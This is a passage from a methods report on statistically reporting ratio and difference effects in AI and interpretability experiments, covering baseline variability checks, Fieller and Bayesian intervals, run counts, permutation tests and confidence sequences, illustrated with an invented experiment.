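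Writing down the ratio's definition in advance also protects against choosing the most striking of several ratios later. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers dated and filed a plan before every experiment they paid for. Each plan included what they would conclude from an unfavourable result, and two of those conclusions appear in the paper. They also used a program to check that every interval described as excluding zero does exclude it.

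### Check the baseline

The next step is to calculate the CV of the baseline mean, which determines most of the ratio's bias and, in experiments like the invented one, most of its scatter.

| CV of the baseline mean | What to report |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | The ratio with a log-scale interval, and the difference |
| From 0.2 to 1/t (0.36 for five runs) | The difference first, then the ratio with Fieller's interval |
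| Above 1/t | The difference, and at most a lower limit for the ratio |

Qiao and colleagues recommend the first threshold for a ratio of means. Above the second threshold, Fieller's interval has no upper limit. The invented baseline, at 0.298, is in the middle row.

This check can fail because five runs give only a rough CV. If the runs are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. It also fails if the baseline occasionally produces a very bad run and the sample contains none. Results from other people's runs of the same baseline are the best protection against both.

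Researchers should report every comparison and use the check only to decide how to describe the ratio. If they dropped comparisons with a noisy baseline, the remaining confidence intervals would no longer contain the true ratio at their stated rate.

### Choose a ratio, a difference or both

Under CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials in medicine, trials with a yes-or-no outcome should report both an absolute and a relative effect. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier version of the checklist, explains that relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different baseline risks but can make an effect on a rare outcome look too important. In one of its examples, nearly 27,000 hospital patients received one of two stomach-acid drugs, and 18.3% died with one drug and 17.5% with the other. The risk ratio was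 1.05 (interval 1.00 to 1.10) and the difference was 0.93 percentage points (−0.01 to 1.88). That difference amounts to almost one extra death per hundred patients, though a ratio of 1.05 sounds negligible.

Medical researchers disagree about the rule that trials should report both relative and absolute effects, and only 8% to 20% of trials follow it, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* prefers absolute effects, while *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* argues that the event rate in each group plus either kind of effect can be enough. The group rates seem most important, since a reader can calculate both effects from them. But a reader can't calculate one effect's interval from the other's without knowing how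 much the runs varied, so AI papers should report both effects with their intervals.

In the invented experiment, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of √(4.5 + 0.8) = 2.30. With 4 degrees of freedom, the interval is 12 ± 2.776 × 2.30, or 5.6 to 18.4, so its upper limit is about three times its lower limit. Fieller's interval for the ratio is 2.3 to 29.5, and its upper limit is about 13 times its lower limit.

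The difference can be estimated much more precisely than the ratio because it depends less on the baseline. If the true baseline were 0.5% instead of 3%, the difference would rise from 12 to 14.5 points, but the ratio would rise from 5 to 30. A laboratory deciding whether to use the suspect data can act on the difference, since even its lower limit means 56 extra bad answers per thousand. The ratio is more useful for predicting what the data would do to a model with a different baseline, if the effect is multiplicative. Researchers with several base models can check this by calculating both measures for each model and seeing which varies less.

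### Choose the interval

| Data | Interval | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Means of a few runs, steady baseline | Delta method on the log scale, with the t multiplier | The upper limit is too low if the baseline is near zero |
| Means of a few runs, noisy baseline | Fieller, with degrees of freedom from the smaller group | Strongly skewed runs; may have no upper limit |
| Rates from independent prompts or people | Score or Bayesian | Too narrow if the outcomes are related |
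| Many prompts within each run | One rate per run, analysed as means, or a multilevel model | Few runs say little about the variation between runs |

Published advice on error bars for language-model evaluations conflicts most over the third row. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the ordinary standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem (averages of large samples are roughly normally distributed). If questions come in related groups, Miller adjusts for the grouping, which tripled the standard error on one reading test. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller takes the difference in score on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences.

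Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for the ordinary standard error. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. They recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or, for a single rate, the Wilson score interval. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in their tests, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for large evaluations with simple sampling, so neither paper supports it as a default.

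The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because Miller concludes from a worked example that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions. For ratios, however, the number of events matters more than the number of questions.

Bowyer and colleagues provide short programs that draw plausible accuracies for two models and calculate the difference or the odds ratio for each draw. Dividing one accuracy by the other in each draw gives a risk ratio instead. The uniform prior can noticeably affect this ratio when events are rare. If covert actions fall from 130 in 1,000 tests to 4 in 1,000, the observed reduction factor is 32.5, but the Bayesian median is about 28.

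When every run answers the same prompts, a multilevel model can estimate both kinds of variation together. For run $i$ and prompt $j$, the probability $p_{ij}$ of a bad answer follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta\,T_i + u_i + v_j$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for treated runs and 0 for baseline runs, $u_i$ is how far the run departs from its group, and $v_j$ is how readily the prompt produces bad answers. The exponential of $\beta$ is an odds ratio. To get a risk ratio, researchers use the fitted model to predict the average rate in each group and then divide.

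With only a few runs, the software may estimate the variation between runs as zero, and the interval then treats all the answers from a run as independent. A prior on that variation prevents this, but the choice of prior affects the interval's width. In simulations with grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from its own priors, but Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than ordinary ones when the priors did not match. With three to five runs, calculating one rate per run is simpler and easier to check.

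### Print every run's value

A paper can list the percentages from ten runs on one line, which lets readers calculate any of the averages and intervals in this report. The list also shows a single extreme run, which a mean and a standard error can hide. If the runs are paired, the paper should list them in pairs. Results for hundreds of features can go in a data file instead.

The text should also define its error bars. According to the NeurIPS conference checklist, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state what source of variation an error bar covers and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also says they should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

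A complete report of the invented experiment takes one paragraph:

> Models trained on the suspect data misbehaved in 15% of answers on average, against 3% for models trained on ordinary data. The difference is 12 percentage points (95% interval 5.6 to 18.4, unpooled t-interval with 4 degrees of freedom). The ratio of means is 5.0 (95% Fieller interval 2.3 to 29.5). Its upper limit is uncertain because the standard error of the baseline mean is 30% of the mean. The unit of replication is the training run. Each group had five independent runs, a number fixed in advance, and the analysis includes all of them. The rates by run were 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6% for ordinary data and 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21% for suspect data. The intervals cover variation between seeds but not between base models or sets of prompts.

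A real paper would also report a control using the unchanged model. If an abstract has room for only one phrase, "15% against 3%, five runs each" is better than "five times as often" because it also gives the baseline and the number of runs.

### Plan the number of runs

The number of runs limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. The test reassigns the group labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every treated run is above every baseline run, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference, so the two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per group there are 70 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03. With five there are 252, and the invented experiment, whose groups do not overlap, gets p =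 0.008.

Pairing runs by seed raises the lowest p-value a permutation test can give, because the test can then only swap the two labels within each pair. The lowest possible p-value is 0.06 with five pairs and 0.03 with six. A t-test can give a lower p-value with three runs, but it assumes a normal distribution, and three runs are too few to check that assumption. Four independent runs per group is therefore a sensible minimum.

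Most studies need more than the minimum. Putting the log ratio into Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio $R$:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\text{CV}^2}{(\ln R)^2} + 1$$

The extra run roughly allows for having to estimate the spread. In the table, every result below four is raised to four.

| CV across runs | True ratio 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
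|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 28% | 26 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 44% | 62 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

Three or four seeds are enough for large effects in stable systems, but confirming a claimed 25% improvement usually takes far more runs than papers report.

The best way to split runs between the groups depends on whether the ratio or the difference matters more. In the invented experiment, the baseline contributes 82% of the variance of the log ratio, while the treated runs contribute 85% of the variance of the difference. With ten runs in total, the ratio would be most precise with seven baseline and three treated runs, and the difference with three baseline and seven treated runs. Equal groups are a reasonable compromise, because the best split for the ratio would reduce the standard error of the log ratio only from 0.33 to 0.31. If several treatments share one baseline, extra baseline runs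 are more useful. With four equally noisy treatments, the baseline should have about twice as many runs as each treatment.

Using more prompts per run reduces the spread between runs much only when sampling noise is a large part of it. With 1,000 prompts per model, sampling noise would account for about 7% of the variance between the invented baseline runs, so using ten times as many prompts would lower the coefficient of variation across runs only from 0.67 to 0.64.

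### Looking at results before the end

Researchers may want to add runs or prompts when a result is borderline, but an ordinary 95% interval does not account for this. If there is no effect and a researcher tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, at least one test will be significant about 19% of the time.

Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method Asiaee used to score circuits, solves this problem with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore look as often as they like and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$, here 5%, among all possible sample sizes. After $n$ prompts, for scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends either side of the average by

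$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. At 2,000 prompts the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for the same kind of interval with a single planned look.

A second version of the interval is much narrower. It uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value $m$ for the true average. After each score $B_t$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)$, where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval consists of every $m$ against which the gambler has less than 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, the gambler's money grows quickly in bets against wrong values. For Asiaee's GPT-2 circuits, the interval at 2,000 prompts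 was about ±0.005. It took 102 prompts to show that the largest circuit's average clipped recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

Confidence sequences suit prompts much better than training runs, because prompts are numerous and take little compute. After five training runs, the simpler version would give ±0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is better to fix the number of runs in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* similarly recommends an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size and a confidence sequence for continuous monitoring. Confidence sequences also need scores with a known minimum and maximum, which a raw ratio lacks, but researchers can compute one sequence for the numerator and another for the denominator and divide their limits.

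### Extra items for interpretability

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap data sets and calling the circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between the results is above 0.8. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means sharing about 89% of their edges. They call the threshold tentative. It is also demanding, since only one of the eight average indices given earlier for their combinations of model and task exceeds it.

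The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. When two circuits of the same size differ in one edge, their index is 0.82 if they have ten edges each and 0.78 if they have eight. The threshold covers only changes in the data, so Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the search settings and the strength of the intervention. Even when the circuit is stable, the ratio may not be, because the control effect in the denominator may still be close to zero.

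In a reporting list that is more directly about effect sizes, Noël asks researchers to state which tokens they measured a feature at and how many, divide the effect by the size of the change that the ablation makes, leave out special tokens such as the marker that begins a text, and report the range of results across reasonable ways of fitting the dictionary. Leaving out special tokens can matter a lot, since including the first token changed the share of variance that one of Google's dictionaries explained from 0.86 to −3.5. Of the five papers Noël checked that ablate single features, four did not state the token in the sections Noël reviewed, and the fifth used one hand-picked token.

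The second item conflicts with the principle behind CONSORT's rule, that an effect should be shown in more than one way. Noël's ratios of 0.68 and 1.69 measure different things, so papers should report both the raw and the divided effect.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they have not seen, then intervene with proper controls and report effect sizes, and finally test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, including 300 newly trained ones, and rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. All 393 interventions on the proposed mechanism had the predicted effect, which would put the true failure rate below about 0.8% if they were independent. The procedure protects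 well against selection, but few groups could train 300 language models. Testing a registered prediction on new prompts or on already released models takes less compute.

None of these checks shows that an intervention measures the right mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that the effect of activation patching can pass through dormant or parallel pathways, so even a precise recovery fraction does not prove that the model normally uses the patched circuit. It argues that papers making causal claims should state their assumptions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications and criticism after publication, along with expert-checked guidelines and a record of what each claim depends on. It cites two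 papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The proposal sets no numerical standard, but it would work better if papers reported the value from every run.

### When only one run is affordable

With one run per group, researchers can make a claim about the two finished models, but a claim about the training data needs an estimate of the variation between runs from other data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this approach on a related problem, where many test questions come from a few sources. One test used 40 programming tasks from a single software project. Resampling whole projects gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu then widened the ordinary intervals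 using the variation between projects in ten other AI systems' results, and the widened intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

The borrowed CV was right for a typical system but not for every one. It also worked badly for a harder statistic, whether a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%. Training runs may be even less predictable, so it is safer to try more than one borrowed CV. If two single runs have a ratio of 3, a CV of 28% gives an interval of 1.4 to 6.5, while a CV of 44% gives 0.9 to 10. Reporting both intervals shows readers that the conclusion depends on the assumed CV.

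When only the treated run is expensive, researchers can repeat the baseline and run the treatment once. With five baseline runs like those in the invented experiment, the 95% prediction interval for the rate in a sixth extends up to 9.1%. A single treated run at 15% would be good evidence of an effect if baseline rates are roughly normally distributed. Without that assumption the evidence is weak, because even a treatment with no effect would have a one in six chance of producing the highest rate of the six runs.

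### The cost of more seeds

Researchers at the largest laboratories usually won't repeat a frontier pretraining run to get an error bar, so a rule that required five seeds would stop some useful results from appearing.

Many of the ratios in this report, however, come from fine-tuning, fitting a dictionary or running prompts, which all take much less compute to repeat than pretraining. Noël trained six dictionaries in about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Trott ran nine seeds at each of four model sizes on a laptop, because other researchers had already trained and released the models.

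Researchers can also run more seeds on a fixed budget by testing fewer conditions. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 combinations of model and data set once each, and could have trained 26 combinations four times each with the same number of runs. Their design is better for estimating an average over many data sets, but repeating fewer combinations would be better for a claim about any particular one.

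The objection is strongest for methods that researchers can test only by pretraining a very large model. A CV measured on small models may not apply at that scale. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models become more alike across seeds late in training, so the small-model CV may be too high. It would be too low if rare failures appear only at scale. For these methods, researchers should report the two measured rates, say that each comes from one run, and leave the multiple out of the headline.
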